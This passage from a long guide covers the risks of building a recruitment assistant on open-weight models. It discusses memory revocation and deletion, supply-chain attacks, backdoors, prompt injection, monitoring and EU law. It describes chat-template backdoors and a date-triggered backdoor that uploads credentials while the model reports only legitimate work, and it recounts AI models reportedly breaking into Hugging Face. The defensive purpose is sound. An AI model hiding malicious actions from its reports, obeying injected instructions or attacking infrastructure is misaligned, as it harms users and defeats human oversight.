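A memory can also be true when the product saves it and become wrong later. Many memory systems keep the old fact but mark it as invalid. This preserves a history, but it works only if the product stops using the fact. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tests whether that happens.

The researchers gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement in nine scenarios, such as exporting personal data or deleting backups. An agent then queried the memory system with an ordinary question and chose between a safe action and an unsafe one that the old policy allowed. The researchers tested nine models and ran each combination of scenario and model ten times. In one set of tests, they marked the old policy as revoked when they entered it, if the memory system supported this.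 In another, they supplied ordinary text, and the system had to detect that the new policy replaced the old one.

| Memory system | With the old policy already marked | With ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned the old policy every time; 44.2% unsafe actions | Marked the old policy in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| mem0, default setting | Withheld the old policy; no unsafe actions | Marked it in none |
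| mem0, set to return expired records | Returned the old policy every time; 42.1% unsafe actions | Marked it in none |
| langmem | Kept no old policy to return | Marked it in none |
| cognee | Kept no old policy to return | Marked it in none |
| Zep | Offers no way to enter a marked policy | Marked it in 6 of 9, but didn't show the mark to the application |

The paper's conclusion that no system enforces revocation in every case fits the results better than the abstract's claim that no system does so by default. mem0's default setting enforced revocation whenever the old policy carried an expiry mark. It failed in the other set of tests because mem0 never added the mark.

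Choosing a better model would not reliably solve the problem. The rate of unsafe actions ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no clear link to capability. The three models the paper groups as open-weight (GLM-5.2, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.6) scored between 33.3% and 41.1%. Telling the models to ignore outdated facts reduced the overall rate only from 43.1% to 37.2%, because the retrieved text didn't indicate which fact was outdated. Removing records marked as outdated before they reached the model reduced the rate to zero. In mem0, a single setting controls whether these records are removed, so the integrator should check it and give memories an expiry date from the start.

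For records without a mark, Shen and colleagues built a guard that sits between the agent and the memory. It first removes everything that the system has marked as revoked. Then, when two facts on the same subject contradict each other, it withholds the older one. If it can't tell which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. In the tests with ordinary text, the guard eliminated the few remaining unsafe actions on mem0. On Zep it reduced the rate of unsafe actions only from 44.9% to 38.9%, and on Graphiti and cognee it made the results slightly worse. Across these tests it also withheld 22 of 132 facts that were still valid, or one in six. For example, the guard might withhold the fact that a candidate is available because an unrelated note seems to contradict it.

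An outdated fact can also keep affecting an agent's decisions after it has been removed. In another experiment on Graphiti, agents that had followed the old policy saved their decisions as new memories. These had no revocation mark, so the filter left them in place, and agents on the next task took the unsafe action 71.6% of the time. When the decisions went through Graphiti's usual extraction step, only 12% reached the store and the unsafe action rate was 7.5%. A product that records its own conclusions should therefore also record which facts they are based on.

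### Deletion

A candidate may ask an agency to delete their details, and the law may require the agency to comply, but the details can be in many places. *MemLeak* (2026) describes how a single fact can spread into text entries, embeddings, images, links between records and facts the model derived from it, while deletion usually removes only the text entry. Ameur and colleagues found that version 2.2.1 of mem0 writes a deleted memory's text into a separate history table.

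Asking the assistant to forget something in conversation rarely works. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on 135 such requests in 50 invented conversations. The best system fulfilled two requests (1.5%), and most fulfilled none. The standard was strict, because a request succeeded only if no follow-up question could recover the information and the system still had its unrelated memories. But the systems also did badly on the separate parts of the test. With one model, mem0 acted as if it had forgotten the information on only 8.5% of direct questions. LangMem managed 37.9% but could then answer only 20% of the questions about things it should have kept. Some systems have no way to act on the request and save it as another message. The paper didn't test direct delete commands, which may work better, so the firm should give recruiters a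 delete button and not rely on chat.

Even after thorough deletion, the remaining records can reveal what was deleted. If an agency deletes a note about a candidate's illness, three interviews moved to fit hospital appointments may still reveal it. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 456 invented secrets in long conversations. They deleted every message that stated a secret and everything the system had derived from it. A model that received all the remaining related records could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets. After the researchers used a model to choose ten more messages to delete, 39% to 76% could still be worked out. These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers designed every secret so that other messages would reveal it.

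Cryptography can at least ensure that deletion reaches summaries, indexes and backups. Ameur and colleagues encrypt each memory with a key that depends on the keys of everything the model read when writing it. Destroying the key to one message then makes every memory written from it unreadable, even in an old backup. In tests on ten conversations, someone with all the files and the current keys could recover 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each memory had an independent key, and none when the keys were linked.

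This method can erase far more than the user asked to delete. If the model wrote a memory from *f* messages and users delete a random share *p* of all messages, the memory survives with probability (1 − *p*)^*f*. With 1% of messages deleted, a memory based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, but one based on a hundred has a 37% chance. In the tests, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of memories when the model summarised whole sessions and 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. An integrator can make deletion much more precise by writing memories from short passages. Short passages also help without encryption, because fewer memories need checking after each deletion.

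### Separating users and keeping records

The recruitment firm serves several agencies, and no agency should see another's candidates. The model can't enforce this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that developers train most models on conversations with one user at a time, so the models don't reliably track which information belongs to whom. It cites leakage rates of about 40% when models summarised meetings with several parties, even with explicit privacy instructions.

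Shared memory makes a product more useful but also more likely to leak information. In simulations for *PiSAs* (2026), combining private and shared memory raised the completeness of agents' work by 14 to 25 percentage points. It also raised the rate at which information reached someone who wasn't allowed to see it, from 15–28% to 36–50%.

Ordinary access control keeps users' memories separate better than instructions to the model do. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which one user's entries turned up in another user's searches. Giving each user a separate store blocked this, and so did filtering records by owner or checking ownership before passing the results to the model. The firm should give each agency its own store, since agencies have no reason to share candidates' files. The choice is harder within an agency.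 Recruiters benefit from shared notes about a candidate, but one recruiter's preference for applicants who live nearby should not affect a colleague's shortlist.

Lin and colleagues also recommend recording where each memory came from and which earlier memories it draws on, and saving copies so the integrator can restore an earlier state. Restoring an old copy can bring back information that somebody has since deleted, so the product has to repeat those deletions afterwards. An audit log can also retain deleted information if it contains the full text of every memory, but it can usually record the source, the time and a reference number instead. The log won't keep a false memory out, but it lets the firm find the replies that used it.

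### One false line in a CV

Suppose an applicant for a warehouse job writes in her CV that the employer now accepts only forklift certificates issued since January 2025. She is wrong, perhaps because she misread an old advertisement. The assistant saves the statement as a fact about the employer. Three weeks later, a man with a valid certificate from 2023 applies to the same employer. The assistant retrieves the memory, describes his certificate as out of date and ranks him last, and the recruiter rejects him.

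| Step | What goes wrong | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| The CV arrives | The model receives it without a label that identifies it as outside text | The firm, by labelling every document with its source |
| The model writes a memory | It turns an applicant's claim into a fact about the employer | The developer, by training models to keep track of sources; the framework author, with a narrower default rule; the firm, by letting CVs create memories only about their senders |
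| The product saves the memory | The record has no source and no expiry date | The memory supplier, by providing these fields; the firm, by filling them in and asking a recruiter to confirm any new requirement |
| The agent summarises the week | The summary repeats the claim without its origin | The framework author or the firm, by carrying sources over into summaries |
| The second applicant's CV arrives | The search returns the false requirement | The firm, by taking requirements only from the job advertisement |
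| The assistant ranks him last | The recruiter sees the ranking but not the memory behind it | The firm, by showing the reason and its source |
| The recruiter rejects him | Nobody compares the reason with the advertisement | The agency, by requiring that check and giving recruiters time for it |

The firm appears in nearly every row, although it created neither the model nor the false statement. Its most reliable option is to limit which subjects can be saved to memory from a CV, because ordinary code can enforce that limit without a model having to judge whether the claim is true. The developer could only make the error less likely in future models.

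If the firm added a second AI model to review rankings, it would achieve little if both models used the same memory. Shen and colleagues had a second agent answer a separately worded question from the same memory store. In runs where the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, the second agent also chose it 96.3% of the time. A recruiter who opens the original job advertisement provides a more independent check.

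If the employer later points out the mistake, deleting the false memory won't be enough. The weekly summary still contains the claim, and the rejected man's certificate is now listed as out of date in his file, which could count against him the next time he applies. The firm has to use its log to find everything that drew on the false memory, and the agency has to reconsider his application and any others the memory affected. Neither the man nor the woman whose CV started the problem could have prevented this, because they can't see what the assistant has stored.

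## How does an integrator check the downloaded model and secure the system around it?

A false memory gets into the recruitment assistant while people are using it. An attacker can also reach the product earlier, through the files the firm downloads, or later, through the tools the model can use and the programs that run it.

### File formats and scanners

Safetensors and GGUF files store a model as data, while pickle, a Python format, stores instructions for rebuilding the model. These instructions can call almost any function on the computer, so loading a pickle file is much like running a program. A malicious file can steal passwords before the model generates any output.

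*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, all with more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including repositories published by OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so a pickle file is not in itself a sign of bad intent. Many repositories keep an old pickle file beside a safetensors version of the same model. *PickleBall* (2025) reported that such mixed repositories had 1.70 billion downloads a month, and that the number was rising. The recruitment firm can download the safetensors file and skip the pickle file.

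Hugging Face scans pickle files and labels them. The usual scanners compare the functions that a file imports with lists of safe and dangerous ones. They can therefore flag harmless models that need functions on the dangerous list and miss attacks that disguise their imports. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in tests by Qin and colleagues. These included all 21 files in the sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". A second scanner, ModelScan, raised far fewer false alarms but missed every example of one type of disguised attack. Neither scanner could examine pickle data in certain kinds of archive.

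The researchers' own scanner caught all 92 malicious files in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. They built the test partly from an attack they had discovered, so the scanner may do worse against unpublished attacks. A loader that refuses all functions outside an approved list is stricter, but it can make harmless models unusable, and PickleBall's loader rejected 51 of 252 harmless models.

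A safe weights format protects only against code in the weights file. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, found that three libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and researchers at Apple could run code hidden in a model's metadata, the descriptive information that accompanies the weights. TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked* reports that fixes for all three were available by mid-2025 and that, despite its title, nobody had seen an attack by December. CybersecAsia adds that Hugging Face has no prominent warning about this risk for safetensors files. If a release comes with program code, as Kimi K3 does, the firm should read the code before running it, or run it on a machine that holds no passwords or CVs.

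### Altered chat templates

The chat template is also a small program that runs on every request. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered the templates of 18 models to add a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contained a particular phrase. The models' factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when the phrase appeared, and their answers showed no measurable change when it didn't.

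The altered files passed all of Hugging Face's automated scans. Filters on the user's message can't catch the attack either, because the template adds the instruction separately. In tests on agents, the attack also got past every defence against injected instructions that two benchmarks offer. One of them was AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces that CAISI has used for its own security tests.

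The risk is greatest for small companies that use GGUF files. Developers usually publish full-precision weights, and volunteers make many of the compressed versions that people run on ordinary hardware. Anyone who handles a file between the developer and the user can change the template without changing the weights. But Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates in more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face. A repository could review them all and then flag any file with an unfamiliar template. The recruitment firm's task is even easier, since it only has to compare its template with the one in the developer's release.

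### Impersonators, checksums and signatures

In May 2026 somebody copied the page of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and published it on Hugging Face under the name "Open-OSS". The copy included a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy became the site's top trending repository, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

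The number of victims is unknown, because the attacker almost certainly inflated these figures. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two machine-generated patterns. HiddenLayer, a security company, also found six repositories with a nearly identical script under another account, some with names that suggested versions of Qwen or DeepSeek models. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter, but anyone who had run the script on Windows had to treat the computer as fully compromised. Popularity is therefore poor evidence that a download is genuine, and it's safer to follow a link from the developer's website.

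A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can show whether the file changed on its way from the developer to the firm. Altering a single weight produces a different code, so if the firm's code matches the one the developer published, the firm has the same file. However, an intruder who can replace a file on a repository may also be able to replace the checksum beside it.

A digital signature removes this weakness if the developer keeps the signing key somewhere else. The developer signs the checksum with a private key, and anybody can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the model is safe. An impersonator can also sign a fake with its own key, so the firm has to get the public key from a source it trusts. Ordinary software has standards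 for tracing a program from source code to finished download, but Fogel and colleagues found no equivalent guarantee for chat templates.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed why independent checks matter. OpenAI's models attacked the company from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported five days later that OpenAI had admitted responsibility. The intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on a data-processing server, then collected credentials and moved into several internal systems.

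Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered public models, but *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that such findings cover only what the company examined. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the intruder gained the ability to change the company's private source code. An integrator with the developer's signature could have checked its own download. Without one, it could at least have compared the file with a copy from another repository, such as ModelScope.

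### Hidden behaviour in the weights

A genuine, unaltered file can still contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input includes a particular trigger. Engineers can't look for a backdoor in a model's weights the way they would look for suspicious lines in a program, because the weights are billions of numbers and no single one reveals what the model will do. Ordinary testing doesn't help much either, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

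Planting a backdoor may take little text. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reported the largest experiment of this kind at the time. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

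The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The larger models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave them no protection. The 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Developers collect much of their training data from the public web, where publishing a few hundred pages is easy.

The experiment doesn't show that 250 web pages could corrupt a finished product, because gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach and the researchers didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor. But when they fine-tuned an existing model, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, and increasing the clean examples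 from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The recruitment firm therefore can't assume that a large collection of genuine CVs would dilute the effect of a few hundred hostile ones in its fine-tuning data.

Backdoors can also make a model take harmful actions. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes two small Qwen models fine-tuned to work normally until the system date reached 2026. From then on, whenever the models used a tool, they added a command to upload the user's credentials. They did this on at least 99.6% of requests, and in the main tests their replies never mentioned it. The larger model matched its average score from before fine-tuning on 18 benchmarks.

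This backdoor needed at least 750 poisoned examples, and most attempts needed about 1,000. A modifier who controls the training data can easily supply that many. Testing the model with a later date would have exposed the problem, but only someone who already suspected that the date mattered would have tried it.

### What detection can establish

Methods for detecting backdoors have improved, though most of the evidence comes from small models with backdoors that researchers planted. Microsoft (2026) developed a scanner that needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on three tendencies of backdoored models: their attention to the trigger is unusual, they can reproduce fragments of the text used to plant the backdoor, and they often respond to incomplete versions of the trigger.

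Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false positives. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A backdoor that makes the model insert a different security flaw into each program it writes would be harder to find. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried Microsoft's approach on their own backdoor and found only weak signs that the model had memorised the planted text. They propose training a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on ordinary prompts, then looking for prompts on which the two still differ. Prompts related to the hidden behaviour ranked far above chance for all eight backdoors they tested, but they had deliberately included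 a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain similar prompts, but an integrator with a narrower set could miss the trigger entirely.

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes another detector, which reached 92.5% accuracy with no false positives but was tested on only one model, which was already known to have a backdoor.

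A clean scan may also no longer apply once a firm fine-tunes the model. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning itself activated the backdoor. A firm that fine-tunes a model after scanning it should scan the finished version too, because that is the version its customers use.

| Check | What a good result establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's signature is valid | The developer approved these files, and nobody has changed them | Somebody planted text in the training data, or the developer added a backdoor |
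| The weights are in safetensors format | Opening the weights file runs no code from it | Code in scripts, metadata or the template |
| The template matches the original | Nobody added instructions to it after release | A fault in the original template |
| The model passes the firm's own tests | It behaves acceptably on those inputs | A trigger that the tests didn't include |
| A backdoor scan finds nothing | The model shows no sign of the backdoors this scanner recognises | Other kinds of backdoor, or one that later fine-tuning activates |

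These checks can establish where a model came from and how it behaves in the cases tested, but they cannot prove that it has no backdoor.

### Flaws in the software that runs the model

The firm also needs serving software, the program that loads the weights and answers requests. Daily Security Review's *Critical Remote Code Execution Flaws Found in AI Inference Engines* describes flaws in several such programs that could let an attacker run code on the server remotely. The cause was unsafe deserialization, the same weakness that makes pickle model files dangerous. An integrator that avoids pickle models could therefore still have the problem in its serving software.

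Other programs that handle models have had similar faults. In September 2025, the Zero Day Initiative, which rewards researchers for reporting software flaws, described one in how NVIDIA's Merlin software loaded saved models, which NVIDIA has patched. An older flaw in llama-cpp-python, a popular library for running GGUF files, let a malicious chat template run code on the machine. Isolating the template from the rest of the system fixes that flaw. Fogel and colleagues' hidden instructions still work on a patched system because they only change the text that the model receives.

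A program's maintainers normally issue security fixes, and whoever runs the server has to install them. When an integrator rents a model, the host runs the server. The recruitment firm runs its own, so it has to follow security notices for the serving software, the agent framework, the memory component and every library they use. The model's developer may have no involvement with any of this software.

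Until the firm installs a fix for a newly published flaw, its safety depends partly on who can reach the server. If the firm kept Gemma 4's unprotected sample settings on a machine connected to the internet, a stranger could try to exploit the flaw within hours. If the server accepts requests only from the firm's own application, an attacker has to break into something else first.

Weights have no equivalent of an automatic security patch. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines without affecting the rest of the program, but a behaviour in a model comes from a great many weights that also affect its other behaviour. To fix a fault, the developer usually has to train the model further, which can change unrelated answers.

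The firm couldn't simply install the corrected weights either, because its product contains a fine-tuned and perhaps quantized version of the old ones. It would have to repeat the fine-tuning and any quantization on the new release, then rerun all its tests. In the meantime, it could block the trigger if the trigger was known, restrict the assistant's tools or take the product out of service. If the developer never published a correction, the firm would have to choose another model.

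### AI bills of materials

A firm can respond to a security notice only if it knows which of its products contain the faulty component. It can look this up in an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a product, with their origins and licences. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP. Both began as formats for ordinary software.

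SPDX 3.0, published in 2024, added separate sets of fields for AI models and datasets. The model fields cover how a model was trained and its known limitations, and the dataset fields cover how the data was collected and whether it contains sensitive personal information. CycloneDX similarly records a model's architecture, training data, test results and intended uses. Either format can also list checksums, so the firm can confirm that the model on its server is the one it tested.

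Integrators often can't complete the fields in a model's bill of materials. On Jewitt and colleagues' figures, a tool that compiled one from Hugging Face's metadata would have to leave the training datasets blank for about 93% of models. It would also copy any mistakes in the licence labels. For Kimi K3, NVIDIA's model card wouldn't supply the missing dataset information either.

The recruitment firm can still record everything under its own control, including the exact download and its checksum, the fine-tuning data, the quantization method, the guard model, and the version of each program. The chat template needs its own entry because somebody can replace it without changing the weights. If a flaw in one version of the serving software becomes public, the firm can search these records to find every affected server.

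### How often models obey injected instructions

The assistant reads CVs from strangers, and these can contain malicious instructions even if the model files are genuine and the software is patched. CAISI uses the term "agent hijacking" for prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. Its results suggest that resistance to these attacks depends heavily on the choice of model, and that some newer open-weight models resist them better than older ones.

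*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a September 2025 report from the US standards agency NIST, covers three DeepSeek models and four American ones. CAISI, which is part of NIST, reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

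An integrator can't tell from this ratio alone how often the attacks worked, since 12% versus 1% and 60% versus 5% give the same ratio. The US government also had an interest in the outcome. The Commerce Secretary presented the evaluation as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

CAISI gave a more favourable assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, in July 2026. It tested the model in a simulated office with hostile instructions hidden in emails, calendar events and documents. For each model tested, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. None of the 31 hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

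The tailored attacks are a better test of how a model would hold up against a determined attacker, because a developer can train a model to resist attacks that are already public. But CAISI tested tailored attacks with only one malicious task and one way of delivering it. As in CAISI's refusal tests, only the American models had filters, so the filters may explain part of the gap. Meta's tests of prompt injection used a different benchmark, so they can't show whether GLM-5.2 is safer than Gemma 4 or Muse Glimmer.

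CAISI's main findings on the Kimi models are about capability. It judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release in November 2025. In 2026, CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known software flaws into working attacks. It had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%. These scores don't measure how easily somebody could hijack the models, but a hijacked agent with more hacking skill could do more damage if it had the necessary tools.

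### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

EHO Musings' *Open vs. Closed Weights* (2026), a newsletter essay, argues that the security boundary lies where the model meets its tools and permissions, not inside the model, and that crossing it should be impossible without approval from something other than the model. The essay quotes OpenAI's finding that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. This is evidence that the surrounding system matters, although a system prompt can only influence a model and can't block its actions.

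The essay also understates the difference between open and closed weights by calling it a detail, because with open weights the recruitment firm has to supply every limit itself.

| Control | Setting for the recruitment assistant | Effect if the model obeys an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | It can read applications, search one agency's files and draft emails, but can't run commands or browse the web | The software refuses requests for any other tool |
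| Credentials | The firm's software holds the passwords and never puts them in the model's input | The model has no password to reveal |
| Isolation | The programs that open CVs and run the model have no internet access | Stolen data can leave only through an email that somebody approves |
| Approval | The software shows the recruiter the exact recipient, text and attachments | The model can't leave out the suspicious part |
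| Logs | The software records every tool call on a separate system | The model can't alter the record |

The approval screen has to take its information from the pending action, because the agent's own description may be false. Pallakonda and colleagues' models uploaded credentials while reporting only the legitimate work. The researchers also note that users tend to check each action at first, then switch to automatic approval once the agent has been reliable for a while. A backdoor that activates on a set date could therefore take effect after users have stopped checking.

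A separate monitor can reduce the number of actions people have to check. Pallakonda and colleagues built one that uses a small classifier to examine every tool call and passes the most suspicious to a language model, which checks whether the user's request justifies them. In a test of about 10,000 calls, it caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. The average delay was half a second. But all the malicious calls contained the same command, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would catch others. The test also used commands for software work, and the monitor might miss an improper email to a candidate.

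The Hugging Face break-in began with a file that the company's servers processed automatically, much as the assistant processes CVs. The intruder used the server that opened this dataset to obtain credentials, then used those to enter other systems. If the recruitment firm opens CVs on a machine with no credentials and no connection to its other systems, an attacker who sends a malicious file has far less to gain.

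Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in that attack failed, according to Fortune, but an automated attacker can easily keep trying. The attack also continued over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. A small firm may have nobody on duty on a Sunday, so it could automatically cut off the assistant's access to its tools after several refused requests and restore it only after an engineer has read the log.

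## Which duties does European Union law give to each actor?

Keeping logs, having people review automated decisions and responding quickly to security flaws are sensible precautions anywhere, and European Union law requires them of some companies or will by the end of 2027. Three laws matter most for a product built on open weights.

| Law | What it covers | Main roles | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
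| AI Act | General-purpose AI models and AI systems | Provider, deployer | Model duties since 2 August 2025; most duties for systems like the recruitment assistant from 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Hardware and software products | Manufacturer, open-source steward | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Personal data | Controller, processor | Since May 2018 |

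A company's role can differ from one law to the next. The recruitment firm is a provider under the AI Act and usually a processor under the GDPR. It may also be a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act, depending on how it delivers its product.

### What a model's developer owes

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and fit into many products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations such as a multiplication) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The amount of training data matters as much as the number of parameters. In the Commission's examples, a model with only 600 million parameters exceeds the threshold because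 its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, while another with 3.8 billion parameters falls below it.

The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, even for free and from outside the EU. When Moonshot uploads Kimi K3 to Hugging Face, the provider is Moonshot, not Hugging Face. Versions that Moonshot later trains from the same base, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, count as the same model, so Moonshot has to keep the model's documentation up to date.

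An integrator can become a model's provider without intending to. If a developer offers a model only outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, but the recruitment firm builds it into a product and sells that product in Europe, the Commission treats the firm as the provider of the model too. The firm would then have to document training it knows nothing about, so it should check for such an exclusion before it downloads a model.

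The table follows the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for integrators | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
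| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The second row matters most to an integrator. The documentation must cover the model's intended tasks, its technical requirements, and the type, origin and selection of its training and test data. A developer that qualifies for the open-source exemption doesn't have to give integrators any of this as a separate document, but it must still publish the model's architecture, capabilities and limitations, and instructions for building it into a product. The recruitment firm would therefore learn how to run the model but would have no right to know how the developer tested it.

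Lawmakers justified the exemption partly by arguing that open releases are already transparent. These releases disclose the weights but mostly not the training data. The European Commission acknowledges this and gives it as the reason open-source developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

### Which open-weight models qualify for the exemption

A free and open-source licence has to let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. Under the guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it sets restrictions based on the number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Apache 2.0, which covers Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer, does neither. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement, so Moonshot probably can't use the exemption. If some companies have to pay for Muse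 Spark Open, Meta probably can't use the exemption for that model either.

Restrictions that protect safety or fundamental rights, such as those in RAILs, are acceptable if they are proportionate to a significant risk and don't unfairly single out particular users. Developers may also check, for security reasons, who is downloading a model. But the Commission treats personal data collected for any other purpose as a form of payment. A developer whose download page asks for a full name and date of birth, as the one for Llama Guard 4 does, could therefore lose the exemption.

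Oddly, an integrator that chooses Kimi K3, which has the more restrictive licence, has a stronger legal claim to documentation under these rules than one that chooses Gemma 4. If Moonshot didn't provide the documentation, the integrator could complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for risks specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than the amount of training suggests, but it can't cite safeguards it has added. This rule is sensible for open weights because their safeguards may not last.

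Some of the duties for these models require more control than the developer of a downloaded model has. The provider must track serious incidents and reassess risks for as long as people use the model, and the Commission can order a recall, but a developer cannot monitor or withdraw downloaded copies. The Commission can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It gained these powers on 2 August 2026, and providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

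### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses computation as an indicator, so a modifier normally becomes a provider if its training takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

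For many language models, the number of operations is about 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The Commission gives this formula for models that use all their parameters for every token. For models like Kimi K3 that use only some of them, engineers usually count just the active ones. The table applies the formula to an imaginary model with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens.

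| Quantity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold for modifiers | One-third of the original | 9.9 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 6 × 32 billion × 1 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁰ |

Since the number of parameters is the same before and after fine-tuning, the test only requires comparing the number of tokens. A modifier would need more than five trillion tokens to exceed the threshold. Fine-tuning on a million CVs of a thousand tokens each would use about a billion, some 5,000 times below the threshold, so the recruitment firm will not come close to it.

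If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. In the example, the threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10²² operations, about a thirtieth of the normal one. The firm's fine-tuning would still be some 170 times too small to reach it. But a company that does much more training could become a provider only because the developer kept its figures secret.

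When a developer keeps the size of its training data secret, a modifier may also be unable to tell which fixed threshold applies. Kimi K3, for example, has 104 billion active parameters, so it would pass 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion training tokens. Without knowing how many tokens Moonshot used, a modifier can't calculate whether the model passed that level and would have to ask Moonshot whether it has systemic risk.

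A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on all the duties for such models.

### The objection about small changes

The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to the effect on its safeguards. Fine-tuning or quantization can weaken them with far less than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

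The Commission set the threshold high because EU product law treats a product as new only after important changes, and because it didn't want modifiers to do a provider's paperwork for every small adaptation. It expects a modifier who uses this much computation to change the model significantly and to add a lot of data, which makes the duties on copyright and training content worthwhile. The threshold is relative so that companies working with small models aren't at a disadvantage. The Commission accepts that few modifiers meet the threshold today and may change its approach as modifiers do more training.

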